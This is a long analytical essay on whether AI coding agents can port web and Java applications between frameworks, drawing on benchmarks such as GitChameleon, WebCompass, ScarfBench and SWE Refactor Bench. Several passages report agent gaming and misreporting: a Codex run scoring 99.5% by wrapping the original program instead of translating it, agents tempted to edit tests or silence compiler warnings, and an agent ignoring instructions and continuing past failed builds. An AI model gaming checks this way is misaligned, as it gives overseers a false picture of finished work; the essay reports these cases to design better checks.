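Search can fail even when an agent uses it every time. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems about 26 Python libraries. Each problem requires code that works with a particular version of a library, and hidden tests check whether the solution works. One problem required a chart made with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a plotting library. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the `bw` parameter, which that version had replaced with two others.

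Misra and colleagues gave models two kinds of help. In one experiment, a search tool added the three pages of documentation that best matched the problem. In the other, if a model's first answer failed, the model received the error message from a short visible test and tried again.

| Model | No help | Documentation from search | Second try with error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
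| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |

The search tool found only about half of the relevant pages. If GPT-4.1's ten-point gain came entirely from problems where the tool found the right page, perfect search might have doubled the gain, which would still have left about 30% of the problems unsolved.

For all four models, an error message helped more than documentation did. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a second try after an error, because the visible test gives hints about the hidden ones. It still suggests that the harness matters a great deal here, since a coding agent routinely gets error messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of the problems as an agent with web search alone and 55.3% when it could also run its code.

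The library versions in this test date from 2014 to 2023, and Misra and colleagues chose them because most of the models had probably seen them in training. The test therefore measures whether a model can keep versions apart. This is easier in one way than learning a new interface, because the model has probably seen the required version, and harder in another, because it may confuse that version with others it has learned. The models did worst on features that were new in the required version. Without help, they solved 25 to 50% of those problems, compared with 55 to 65% of the problems about changes in what an existing function does.

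### How Svelte's maintainers dealt with old habits

Svelte 5 came out in late 2024 and changed how components keep track of data. Models had been trained on a lot of Svelte 4 code and hardly any Svelte 5. Mainmatter's *Agentic Engineering with Svelte*, an account by one of the framework's maintainers, reports that developers who asked for Svelte got the previous version at best, and often a mixture of Svelte templates and React functions. Some developers who wanted to use Svelte at work couldn't recommend it, because their colleagues would have had to give up AI help.

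In December 2024 the maintainers published the whole documentation as plain text under llms.txt, along with a text version of each page. This helped, but not enough, so they built a documentation server that lets an agent look up a page before writing code, and added a tool called the autofixer that checks the code afterwards.

The autofixer runs Svelte's compiler and an ordinary code checker, then looks for mistakes typical of language models. In Svelte 4, code reads certain shared values by putting a dollar sign before their name. Models carried a garbled version of this into Svelte 5, writing `count.$` where they needed `count.value`. No ordinary checker would forbid `count.$`, because a programmer might have named a property `$`. The autofixer handles this without determining whether the property exists. It sends the agent a message that Svelte 5 doesn't need the dollar sign, with a request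 to check for the property or change the code.

The autofixer also checks for code that works but is poor Svelte. Models often stored a calculated value, such as the double of a number, separately and wrote code to update it whenever the number changed. The autofixer recommends `$derived`, a simpler Svelte 5 feature for such values. The page's user would see no difference, so a behavioural test would pass either version.

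Later the maintainers wrote a skill that covers good practice in Svelte. They also added a subagent, a separate copy of the agent that edits one component in its own context window. One maintainer says model quality drops quickly after about 100,000 tokens, and documentation and autofixer messages both use tokens.

His account contains no measurements, and Mainmatter sells Svelte consulting. Newer models had also trained on more Svelte 5 by then, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the tools. Still, the maintainers offered complete documentation first and found that, with the models of the time, they also needed a program to catch code written the old way. A small team can build such a program, so this obstacle is much easier to overcome than a lack of ten million websites.

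### Do models write better React than Vue or Angular?

If a model's skill in a framework depended only on the number of training examples, models should do better in React than in its rivals. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same 180 tasks in React, in Vue and in plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The tasks were split equally between building a new site, changing an existing one and repairing one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the results. The table gives scores out of 100 for how well the new sites started up and ran, and for how well the changes hit the right places in the code.

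| Model | New site: React | New site: Vue | New site: plain | Change: React | Change: Vue | Change: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 65 | 75 | 44 | 46 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 71 | 75 | 54 | 44 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79 | 73 | 79 | 56 | 40 | 78 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 46 | 42 | 62 | 21 | 15 | 26 |

Vue came last in five of the eight comparisons and scored lowest in most cases across the whole study. But Gemini scored ten points higher in Vue than in React when building new sites, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better in Vue at both kinds of task. For changes, the gap between React and plain code was larger than the gap between React and Vue in all four models. React's popularity doesn't make it the easiest choice for a model.

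Lei and colleagues suggest that Vue's file format causes the difficulty. A Vue component usually combines a template, program logic and styling in one file, with a different syntax for each, whereas React keeps the template inside ordinary JavaScript. This is plausible, but they didn't test it against the simpler explanation that Vue has fewer examples on the web.

Results for Angular fit the simpler explanation badly. *DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recreate web pages from screenshots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code compiled 95% of the time in React and 97% in Vue, but only 69% in Angular. Yet Angular was slightly more popular than Vue in a survey the paper cites, at 17.1% to 15.4%, with React at 39.5%. The screenshots came from different sites for each framework, but Angular code also compiled least often when models rebuilt pages originally made with something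 else.

When the models edited existing code, Angular's disadvantage mostly disappeared. On a ten-point scale for how well the edit met the request, Claude scored 8.2 in React, 8.4 in Vue and 8.0 in Angular, and GPT-4o did slightly better in Angular than in the other two. This supports Kinlan's concession that a model has examples to follow in an existing codebase. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o translated the Angular projects from React and Vue projects, and people then checked and corrected the translations. The models are from early 2025 or before, so the 69% is weak evidence about current agents.

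These studies give reason to doubt that a framework's popularity alone determines quality. But they compare frameworks that every model has seen many times, so they can't show whether an agent can learn a new one.

### Libraries that no model has seen

The cleanest way to test whether a model can learn a framework from its documentation is to use a library that was invented for the test or never published. With a public library, an agent may succeed because its training data included an example, or fail because the data covered an old version. If the library is absent from the training data, the agent can rely only on the documentation, trial and error, and general programming skill. Researchers can also rewrite or withhold the documentation to see how the results change.

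Zhang, Li and colleagues came close to this design in *To See is Not to Master* (2026). They wrote 356 problems for two Python libraries that first appeared in 2024 and changed a lot during 2025, and they picked models that had probably not trained on the versions used. To rule out search failures, they included in the prompt an exact description of every function the solution needed.

Even with documentation, the models failed more often than they succeeded. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 30% to 39% on one library and from 27% to 38% on the other. Llama 3.1 70B gained 8 points on the first and 21 on the second, where it reached 49%. Some of the programs that succeeded without documentation didn't use the library, so the starting figures overstate how much the models knew about it.

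This is the strongest evidence that giving a model the right page isn't enough, but the failures that Zhang and colleagues describe look easy for an agent to fix. In one, the description required at least one input to a multiplication to be in the library's own array format, and it included the function that converts ordinary data. The model skipped the conversion. In another, it passed one argument to a function that needed three. Both programs stopped with an error message that identified the problem, but the model, a small one from an older generation, had no chance to read the message and try again.

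Zhang and colleagues got larger gains from training. They had models write practice problems and solutions based on the library's documentation, threw out those that failed automatic checks, and trained the models on the rest. The trained models scored 14 to 32 points higher than the same models did without documentation, depending on the model, the library and the number of attempts allowed. The filtering was necessary because 46% of the examples that DeepSeek-V3 wrote directly from one library's documentation had obvious runtime errors. The experiment suggests that the kind of practice a company could give its model in Solid also works when the model starts with little more than a manual.

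*Learning from Execution* (2026) proposes that an agent keep what it learns from test results and error messages for later tasks, an approach between reading documentation and training the model. It argues that a model that only reads documentation has to learn the library again every time. A harness could store these lessons in its memory without changing the model.

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, 2026) tested agents on 242 problems across 15 newly written libraries. An agent wrote each library from a description of what the library should do, and agents from three model families then wrote programs with it. The agents did adopt the new libraries, but they often wrote their own code for things the library already offered. They also underused human-written libraries in this way, so unfamiliarity is probably not the main reason. But on 11 of the 15 tasks, the designing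 agents had reproduced the basic concepts of an existing library, so an agent that knew the existing library would have found much of the new one familiar.

Agents may also work around what they haven't learned. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that the strongest agents wrote reusable helpers in a language they knew and used them to handle the unfamiliar one. This is impressive and would be good enough for many tasks, but it could defeat the purpose of a port. An agent might build an imitation of React inside the new framework and leave the application's structure as it was. The pages would work, but developers who wanted to get away from React would still be maintaining something very like it.

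### What would show that reading is enough

A convincing test would use an invented framework whose rules differ enough from React's that guessing rarely works. Agents should solve few of the tasks without the manual. When they have the manual in the repository and can run their code, they should do about as well as on the same tasks in React, at a similar cost. People who had learned the framework would also have to accept the code about as often as React developers accept the React version, because behavioural tests can't detect code that imitates React or misuses a feature.

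A gap of five percentage points or less between the frameworks seems close enough, though the threshold is a judgement. If agents succeed about 80% of the time, measuring the gap to within five points either way takes roughly 500 tasks in each framework, many more than Vercel appears to have used. The test should also record which pages the agent opened. If the agent never opened the manual, it needs a better harness or a clearer instruction. The problem is in the model if the agent read the right page and still wrote React.

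If agents that had read the right pages still scored 20 points lower in the new framework than in React, that would support the view that training on a framework matters more than reading its documentation. The next step would be to repeat the test with later models. If their React scores rose but the gap stayed the same, performance in new frameworks would depend on training data even during rapid progress.

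With the agents of late 2026, there will most likely be a small gap in whether the application works and a larger one in how well the code uses the framework. Vercel's result supports the small gap, as does agents' ability to correct many of the errors that made the models fail in Zhang and colleagues' test. Svelte's autofixer and the underused libraries in Orlanski's work suggest the larger gap. Both predictions are guesses for an invented framework on this scale.

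## What porting a React application requires, step by step

An agent that writes good Svelte could still produce a bad port, because the new version has to preserve the behavior that users and other programs rely on, including behavior nobody planned. Svelte 5 is a useful example because it updates the page very differently from React, although it is an easier target than a framework too new to be in any model's training data.

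### Recording what the application does

The agent begins by listing the application's behaviours. Take a search box that fetches results as the user types and shows as many as the user has chosen in the settings. Its list might read:

- Results appear while the user is still typing.
- A slow reply to an earlier query never replaces the results of a later one.
- Changing the number of results in the settings repeats the search.
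- The count above the list matches the list.
- Clicking the label puts the cursor in the field.

The agent has to read the code and use the application in a browser to write this list. A stronger model should notice more, such as the rule about slow replies, which may appear in the code only as a single flag. But no model can tell from code whether an oddity is a bug or something customers depend on, so somebody who knows the customers has to decide.

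A behaviour missing from the list is hard to notice later because no test will cover it. The old application may also change during the port. *How we Rewrote 130K Lines from React to Svelte in Two Weeks* describes this problem at the company behind the Strawberry browser. Its engineers kept the old React code next to the new code as a reference, but colleagues kept adding features to the original, so the new version launched with a few features missing. A freeze on new features, rather than a better model, would have prevented this.

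Next, the agent turns the list into behavioural tests and runs them against the React version, where they should all pass. The tests also need to fail when the behaviour is wrong, which the agent can check by breaking the React version on purpose. The test for the rule about slow replies has to hold back the first reply until the second has arrived. Replies on a developer's machine usually come back in order, so a simpler test would pass even without the flag.

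The tests should run against the released version of the application. During development, React normally starts each component, cleans it up and starts it again to expose missing clean-up code. React's *Synchronizing with Effects* explains that a developer therefore sees two requests where the released version sends one. If a test is recorded during development, the Svelte version might have to send both requests to pass.

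An agent that has to make tests pass may change the tests. Kiráľ's *Lessons from testing AI agents for multi-framework apps* describes Claude Code's ports of a small sample application for the software company Kontent.ai. His prompt forbade the agent to update the reference screenshots or the test logic. Since the agent sometimes ignored other instructions, making those files read-only in the harness would be safer.

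### From the manual to a plan

The agent then has to find the Svelte counterpart of each React concept. Cogley's *Migrate to Svelte 5* lists such counterparts. React's `useState`, which holds a value that the component remembers, becomes `$state`. `useMemo`, which keeps a calculated value until its inputs change, becomes `$derived`. Svelte calls `$state` and `$derived` runes.

The difficult one is `useEffect`, which runs code after React has updated the page, for example to contact a server. Svelte has a similar feature, `$effect`, but Markus Andersson, the engineer who began Strawberry's port, found that models follow React patterns and overuse it, losing much of Svelte's speed. Both frameworks' documentation advises against using effects just to keep one value in sync with another, and Svelte's *$effect* page describes the feature as "something of an escape hatch". The agent therefore has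 to work out what each React effect is for, because the best translation often doesn't use an effect.

A stronger model should write better Svelte code, but written rules already help. Andersson spent about a day collecting advice on good Svelte code, such as avoiding `$effect`, before the agents ported anything. But some rules need to be enforced automatically. In one of Kiráľ's ports, the agent repeatedly switched runes off even though the prompt asked for them.

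Other questions affect the whole application, such as where to keep shared data and which code to run on the server. The company Siro, which ported its web application in the other direction, from Svelte to Next.js, settled every architectural question before its agents began. Otherwise, agents working in parallel could answer the same question differently. An agent can propose answers, but the people who will maintain the application should choose.

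The plan also has to cover libraries that work only with React. For each one, the agent looks for a Svelte equivalent or a plain JavaScript library that works with any framework, and writes a replacement if it finds neither. A missing library usually stops the build, but a replacement that lacks a keyboard shortcut is harder to notice, as is the loss of a feature the library supported. Kiráľ found that giving Claude direct links to suitable libraries kept it from removing the application's formatted text.

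Strawberry found Svelte packages for almost everything except drag and drop in its tab bar. Building that took longer than any other part of the port, and it was still not fully stable at launch. A better model might have finished sooner, but whether the feature was worth the time was a business decision. Some gaps are too large for a port to fill. Cogley notes that Svelte has no equivalent of React Native, so a company that shares code between its website and phone apps would have to stop doing so if it switched.

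### One component in both frameworks

Here is the search box in React, without its import lines:

```jsx
export function Search() {
  const limit = useContext(ResultLimit);
  const [query, setQuery] = useState('');
  const [results, setResults] = useState([]);
  const summary = `${results.length} found`;

  useEffect(() => {
    let ignore = false;
    async function load() {
      const found = await search(query, limit);
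      if (!ignore) setResults(found);
    }
    load();
    return () => { ignore = true; };
  }, [query, limit]);

  return (
    <>
      <label>
        Search
        <input value={query} onChange={e => setQuery(e.target.value)} />
      </label>
      <p>{summary}</p>
      <ul>{results.map(r => <li key={r.id}>{r.title}</li>)}</ul>
    </>
  );
}
```

A good port to Svelte 5 looks like this:

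```svelte
<script>
  const limit = getContext('resultLimit');
  let query = $state('');
  let results = $state([]);
  let summary = $derived(`${results.length} found`);

  $effect(() => {
    let ignore = false;
    async function load() {
      const found = await search(query, limit());
      if (!ignore) results = found;
    }
    load();
    return () => { ignore = true; };
  });
</script>

<label>
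  Search
  <input value={query} oninput={e => (query = e.target.value)} />
</label>
<p>{summary}</p>
<ul>
  {#each results as r (r.id)}<li>{r.title}</li>{/each}
</ul>
```

In both versions, the effect sends the query to the server and returns a clean-up function. When the query changes, the framework runs the clean-up function before it runs the effect again. The clean-up function sets the old `ignore` flag to true, so a late reply to the earlier query is ignored.

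The number of results is a user setting shared by many components. React passes it down through a context, which lets a component read a value set by one that contains it. Svelte has contexts too, but in the port the context holds a function, and each call to `limit()` returns the current number. Svelte's *State management* recommends this pattern so that components get later changes.

Agents already handle this kind of translation well. Kiráľ's agent converted components in under ten minutes, although his application was small. Most failures show up as a failed build or test. Kiráľ's agent sometimes carried on after a failed build, but a harness can prevent that by blocking work on the next component until the build and tests pass.

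### Code that compiles and behaves differently

Some mistakes produce a Svelte component that builds and looks right but behaves differently from the original. React recalculates `summary` on every update because it calls the component function again, but Svelte runs the script only once, when it creates the component. If the agent had copied the line `const summary = ...` unchanged, the page would show "0 found" above a full list.

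Svelte's guide to state management includes an example of this bug. A blog page calculates an article's reading time and stores it in an ordinary variable. When a reader follows a link from a short article to a long one, Svelte reuses the page component, so the page still shows the short article's reading time. A test would reveal the bug only if it followed the link instead of opening each article afresh.

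The compiler can catch many of these mistakes. Svelte's *Compiler warnings* explains how the compiler flags likely errors, and Supermodel Tools' *warnings.json* includes a warning that a reference "only captures the initial value" of a variable. But code with warnings still compiles, and an agent can silence a warning with a comment, so the harness should reject new warnings and new silencing comments until someone approves them.

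Event names cause a different problem. React's *&lt;input&gt;* explains that `onChange` runs at every keystroke in a text field. The browser's own `change` event waits until the user leaves the field, according to *HTMLElement* in MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers. Svelte uses the browser's events, so if an agent turns `onChange` into `onchange`, a search box does nothing while the user types. A test that types a query and then clicks elsewhere would still pass, so the test has to check the results while the cursor is in the field. Replacing every `onChange` with `oninput` isn't ideal either, because MDN's *Element* suggests `change` for checkboxes, where `input` has not always fired reliably.

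React also controls what a text field contains. If a field accepts only digits and its handler ignores letters by leaving the state unchanged, React restores the old text after each rejected keystroke. Svelte's *Lifecycle hooks* explains that Svelte updates only the parts of the page that depend on changed state. The state hasn't changed here, so in Svelte the letter will probably stay in the field.

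Dependencies cause subtler errors. In React, the list `[query, limit]` determines when the effect runs again, and React's *useEffect* describes how a code checker verifies that the list is complete. Svelte instead records which state the effect reads while running, but doesn't track state read later, after an `await` or inside a timer.

Suppose the React version waits 300 milliseconds before searching, to avoid a request for every letter. This is a natural translation of its effect:

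```js
$effect(() => {
  if (!query) return;
  const timer = setTimeout(() => load(query, limit()), 300);
  return () => clearTimeout(timer);
});
```

Svelte records `query` because the first line reads it immediately, but only the timer reads `limit()`. The search still runs when the user types, but no longer reruns when the setting changes. Reading `limit()` into a variable before starting the timer fixes this. Conversely, if someone left `limit` off the React list on purpose and silenced the checker, a Svelte effect that reads it immediately will run more often than the original. Svelte's `untrack` function prevents that.

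Code that runs after a delay can also read different values in Svelte than in React. Each React effect keeps the values from the update that created it. If the React version logged `query` when a reply arrived, it would log the text sent in that request. Svelte state behaves like an ordinary variable, so the same line would log whatever the user had typed by then. Svelte warns about some state read after an `await`, but an agent can't count on a warning for every delayed read.

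The documentation explains most of these differences, so a stronger model should avoid more of them. A harness that runs the right tests can already catch them with today's models, but someone has to think of testing what happens when the setting changes while there is text in the search box.

### Comparing the two versions

Once the port runs, the agent can perform the same actions in both versions, with the same data, and compare the pages, the requests and the stored records. The harness handles most of this, and it has to give both versions the same clock and server replies. Screenshots catch broken layouts but can't show that a search ran too late. When the versions differ, the agent can often find the cause, but a person may have to decide whether the difference matters.

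A team porting an application needs to choose in advance how it will measure speed. In its blog post, Strawberry reports that a new tab showed its first content after 124 milliseconds, down from 300. In its release notes, it reports that the same page loaded in under 100 milliseconds, down from 466. These are different measures, and either would be a reasonable target. Some of the gain had little to do with Svelte, since Strawberry's blog post credits 200 milliseconds to removing unused code from the files the browser loads.

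Svelte's compiler warns about some inaccessible markup, but Svelte's *Accessibility warnings* says many problems can be found only by checking the running application with other tools and by hand. For example, a React label can point to its field with `htmlFor`, which HTML calls `for`. If the agent copies `htmlFor` into Svelte, the page looks the same, but a screen reader may no longer announce the label. Tests that find each field by its label would catch this. Someone should also try the main tasks with a keyboard and a screen reader.

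Many applications build the first version of a page on the server, so users see something before the JavaScript has loaded. The browser then connects the framework to the existing page, a step called hydration. Effects don't run on the server in either framework, so the search box arrives empty in both. But Svelte's `onDestroy` does run on the server, so if an agent moves clean-up code from a React effect into `onDestroy`, that code may try to use a browser window that doesn't exist.

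The worst mistake at this stage is to store a user's data in a variable shared across the whole server. Svelte's guide to state management gives an example in which Alice submits a secret and Bob sees it when he visits the same page. An agent could easily make this mistake with the search box by moving the shared setting into a module that every component imports. According to Svelte's documentation, such modules are fine in many cases, but state changed during server rendering may reach the next user. A test with one user would not reveal this leak, so the comparison needs at least two users with different settings.

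### Review

The reviewer looks for problems the tests can't measure, such as code that imitates React, needless effects and silenced warnings. Strawberry's port added 103,000 lines in two weeks. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 206 hours, or about five working weeks, to read them all.

Reviewers will read the riskiest parts closely and sample the rest. An agent can review the code first, preferably using a different model from the one that wrote it, so that the two are less likely to share misunderstandings. However much models improve, someone will still have to accept responsibility for the release.

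### How small error rates add up

A port can fail even when the agent gets nearly every component right. Suppose an application has n components, the agent makes an error in each with probability e, and the tests catch a share c of those errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that no error escapes is:

P = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

With 200 components, a 1% chance of an error in each and no tests, P is 0.99^200, or 13%. If tests catch 90% of errors, the chance of an unnoticed error falls to 0.1% per component and P rises to 82%. These rates, like the others in this table, are illustrative.

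| Errors per component | No tests | Tests catch 9 in 10 | Tests catch 99 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |

On these assumptions, tests that catch 90% of errors help as much as a model that makes 90% fewer errors. So a team porting its application next year could gain a lot from better tests even if models stopped improving.

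Real errors are correlated, because an agent that misunderstands `onChange` will probably get every text field wrong. Suppose the 200 components form 20 groups of ten, and each group has a 1% chance of a shared misunderstanding that spoils all ten components. The average number of faulty components is still two, but the chance of a clean port without tests is 0.99^20, or 82%, instead of the 13% for independent errors. A shared misunderstanding is also easier to notice because it affects ten components at once, and the same fix often works for all ten.

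Clustering also makes extra tests less useful. A second set of tests that independently caught nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise the chance from 82% to 98%. If the agent wrote both sets with the same misunderstanding, the second would add nothing. For example, an agent that wrongly makes a search start when the user leaves the field will also write a test that leaves the field. Tests recorded from the React version are less prone to this problem, provided they include the right actions.

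The formula also leaves out errors between components, such as a setting that is changed on one page but doesn't update on another. But most teams don't need a clean port. The old application has bugs too, and a team that can quickly switch back to it may accept a few new ones.

### When the claim would be true

Someone who says that an agent can read the documentation and port the application may mean a supervised port, in which people make decisions, check the work along the way and approve the result. For example, Code with Andrea reports that a developer who used agents to move a site to the Astro framework oversaw every task and pull request. In an unattended port, the agent receives the old application and the manual, and people see only the finished version.

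An unattended port has to meet all of the following conditions, which run roughly from those already met to those most in doubt:

1. **The agent can open the current documentation and the old code.** This is already routine.
2. **It can build both versions, use them in a browser and read the errors.** Kiráľ's agent had the tools for this.
3. **It can translate ordinary components.** In Kiráľ's tests this went smoothly for Solid, Vue and Svelte. His ports to Angular and React Native failed, often because the code didn't build, though newer agents may do better.
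4. **A failed build or test stops the work, and the agent can't change the tests.** Any team can set this up, but somebody has to do it.
5. **Every React-only library has a replacement, or the agent can write one.** This depends on the application.
6. **The new code uses the framework as experienced developers would.** Agents need strict rules for this even in Svelte, and probably more help in a framework they haven't trained on.
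7. **The tests cover nearly everything that users rely on.** Many old applications probably lack such tests, and an agent writing them may overlook the same behaviours that it later breaks.
8. **The agent recognises decisions that belong to people and stops to ask.** An agent that pushes on after a failed build can't yet be trusted to do this.
9. **So few errors escape the automatic checks that nobody needs to look for more.** This would need evidence from many finished ports of large applications.

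A supervised port needs the first four, and people can make up for shortfalls in the rest, though this takes their time. A stall would hurt unattended ports more, because good design choices and well-timed questions depend largely on the model.

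## What happened when agents were asked to port whole applications

In controlled tests, agents working alone almost never produce a complete replacement for an application, yet companies report using agents to port codebases of more than 100,000 lines in two weeks or less. The tests and company reports use different definitions of success, the companies' agents had more help, and failed ports rarely become public.

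### Ports between Java frameworks

*SCARFBENCH* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) covers more framework ports than any other controlled test, though it uses server software rather than web front ends. Experts wrote each of its 34 Java applications in three frameworks, Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. An agent receives one version and has to produce another, which makes six possible ports per application and 204 in total. Twenty-nine of the applications are small and exercise one part of a framework, such as file uploads. The other five are complete systems, including a stock-trading site and a records system for a veterinary clinic.

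These ports involve much more than renaming functions. In the clinic application, Spring needs only a three-line interface and generates the database queries itself. The Jakarta version needs 14 lines, hand-written queries and separate configuration files that refer to the code by name. The compiler doesn't check those names, so a misspelt one may cause no error until the application runs.

Each port had to compile, then start, and then behave correctly in tests that used it from outside. The experts wrote 1,331 of these tests, and their own versions passed, so the tasks are possible. A port that failed to compile or start scored zero on its tests, however much of its code was right. Visible details counted as behaviour, so a page whose address ended in `.xhtml` had to keep that address.

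The table shows the results when agents had skills for the pair of frameworks. The last column for each size gives the share of all tests passed.

| Agent | Small: compiled | Small: started | Small: tests | Whole: compiled | Whole: started | Whole: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 93% | 28% | 7% | 87% | 40% | 12% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 61% | 15% | 53% | 7% | 0% |
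| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 79% | 52% | 14% | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 72% | 52% | 14% | 57% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen CLI, Qwen3.5 | 74% | 36% | 11% | 50% | 10% | 3% |

The best agents passed 15.3% of the tests on small applications and 12.2% on whole ones. Only one of the 204 ports ended with a version that passed its full set of tests. (Claude Code's compile rates may be too high in this table. The paper's breakdown by direction averages to 69% for small applications and 63% for whole ones.)

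Results varied widely by target framework. Ports to Jakarta passed the behavioural tests 2% of the time, compared with 12% for Spring and 14% for Quarkus, and 57% of the Jakarta ports didn't compile. The best result on whole applications came from Claude Code, which passed 50% of the tests when porting from Spring to Quarkus.

The form of the instructions mattered about as much as the choice of agent. Pavuluri and colleagues also ran every port with one long prompt instead of the skills. On small applications, Gemini's ports started 7% of the time with the long prompt and 61% with skills, and passed 2% of the tests compared with 15%. Claude Code did better with the long prompt on the same applications, passing 12% of the tests compared with 7% with skills.

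### How much weight the Java results can bear

ScarfBench is good evidence that the agents of early 2026 needed supervision to port an application from one framework to another, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would fail in practice.

Each agent had one attempt at each port under each kind of instruction, and nobody asked it to try again when the result didn't work. Pavuluri and colleagues estimate that all the runs together cost about $4,958, or roughly $2.40 each. A company porting a real application would pay for many more attempts.

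Some failures may not have been the agents' fault. Among small applications that started but failed a test, the paper classifies 33% to 62% of the failures, depending on the agent, as network or infrastructure problems. These could include both faults in the port, such as listening at the wrong network address, and faults in the test setup, such as giving up too early on a slow container. But even if the test setup caused all of these failures, at most 61% of Gemini's ports of small applications could have passed, because the rest never started.

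Another weakness is that the results may overstate the agents' ability. The applications come from public repositories, so the models had probably seen many of them in training, perhaps in the target framework too, yet the agents still failed.

The numbers for Java server frameworks are also hard to apply to web front ends. Many of the failures involved packaging, server configuration and database connections, which a move from React to Svelte mostly doesn't affect. A React port isn't necessarily easier, though, because front ends have their own difficulties, such as the timing of effects.

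### When the old code passes every test

If a port is judged only by its behaviour, an agent can get full marks by handing back the original application unchanged, because the original passes every test. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this blindness in *SWE Refactor Bench*. In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe an early trial in which Codex scored 99.5% on ten translations between programming languages. In five of the ten, the "translation" was a wrapper that ran the original program.

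Hong and colleagues therefore judge each port in three stages:

1. **Did the port happen?** A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers a list of questions, such as whether the build still compiles any of the old source. It answers each question three times and the majority counts. One failed question means a score of zero.
2. **Did the behaviour survive?** The port has to pass every one of a set of hidden tests recorded from the original. The tests contain 130,118 checks across all the tasks, and one wrong result again means zero.
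3. **Can anyone find a difference?** Six coding agents get an hour each to compare the two versions. An agent that claims a difference has to supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the port.

A port that reaches the last stage scores 0.4 + 0.6 × s/6, where s is the number of agents, out of six, that found no difference. If two agents find a difference, the port scores 0.8. Hong and colleagues accept a port only if all six find no difference.

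The 20 tasks use real open-source projects. Seven change the programming language, seven the framework, three the platform and three the build tools. Agents had between 6 and 30 hours for each task, could run the original application without limit, and had no internet access. Hong and colleagues tested 26 combinations of eight models and various effort settings, running each combination once on every task.

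How well the agents did depends on where one draws the line:

| Standard | Runs that met it, of 520 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The port happened | 340 | 65% |
| It also passed 99% of the checks | about 197 | 38% |
| It passed 99.9% | 123 | 24% |
| It passed all of them | 88 | 17% |
| None of the six agents found a difference | 28 | 5% |

Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 47.0 out of 100 at its second-highest effort setting. Hong and colleagues accepted 5 of its 20 ports. GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 28.5. Opus 5 cost about $75 per task at that setting, or about $300 per accepted port, which is cheap if someone can identify the five good ports.

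These scores are noisy. Opus 5 scored only 31.0 at its highest effort setting, but each task is worth five points, so different results on three or four tasks would explain the drop. The drop isn't good evidence that more effort makes the model worse.

### A port from Vue to React

One of the tasks is to port Conduit, a demonstration blogging site of 2,261 lines, from Vue 2 to React 18. Developers have published versions of the site in many frameworks, including React, so the models' training data probably included a finished React version.

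All 26 runs produced a real React application. Five passed all 21,769 checks, and Hong and colleagues accepted two. Four different models each produced a port that failed only one check, the same one each time. The original site changes the address from `/` to `/#/` when it opens, while the React version leaves it at `/`.

Hong and colleagues write that this breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site. That seems too strong for ports that passed the other 21,768 checks, and a developer who learned of the difference could probably fix it in minutes. Still, the agents had the original and could have opened it to see what the address did. Comparing the two versions is supposed to catch such differences, and the agents either didn't compare them carefully enough or didn't think the address mattered.

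The differences that got past the fixed tests were often even smaller. In a package server that agents moved between two Go frameworks, an upload request with an extra space in one header went to different code after the move. Customers may never have sent such a request. The agents that looked for differences usually found one quickly, in a median of 17 minutes, and a team could run the same kind of search on its own port and give the results to the agent that wrote it. Agents in the test couldn't fix their ports this way, so the drop from 88 ports to 28 probably overstates how many would stay broken in practice.

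The 252 runs that completed the port but failed the fixed tests are harder to dismiss. Many came close to passing, but a run can pass nearly all of a test's thousands of checks and still have a whole page that doesn't work.

Across all seven framework tasks, Hong and colleagues accepted 14 of 182 runs. Nine of the 14 were ports of the smallest program, a file-upload server of 803 lines. Excluding that program, they accepted 5 of 156 runs, or about 3%.

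### Ports that imitate the original

The check for whether a port happened also catches problems subtler than cheating. Five runs moved cmark, a text-formatting library, from C to Rust and passed every behavioural check, but all five scored zero because the agents had copied the C program's structure almost statement for statement. They also kept its manual memory handling, although Rust's automatic memory safety is the usual reason for such a move.

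A Svelte port that imitates React would fail in the same way. Whether it should score zero depends on why the team wanted to move, since a company that only needs smaller downloads might accept React-style code.

A model made these judgements. Two software researchers independently judged 156 of the runs and agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter. According to Hong and colleagues, this strictness led to the rejection of at most two runs that had passed every behavioural check, so it can't explain the low acceptance rate.

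### Large programs, and agents that stop early

Conduit is tiny by commercial standards. RepoMod-Bench better shows what happens as programs grow, although its agents translate programs between languages rather than frameworks. It has 21 projects, from a 14-line web service to a 211,000-line calculator, with 11,616 hidden tests. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the leading models of late 2025.

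| Size of the original | Projects | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 7 | 66.9% |
| Over 50,000 lines | 11 | 15.3% |

Li and colleagues call this a scaling collapse. Size is only part of the explanation, because the large projects are also more specialised. The 211,000-line calculator does symbolic mathematics, and no agent got beyond basic arithmetic. In the middle group, all four agents ported a 19,300-line query tool almost perfectly, but no port of a 50,000-line accounting program passed more than 9.1% of its tests.

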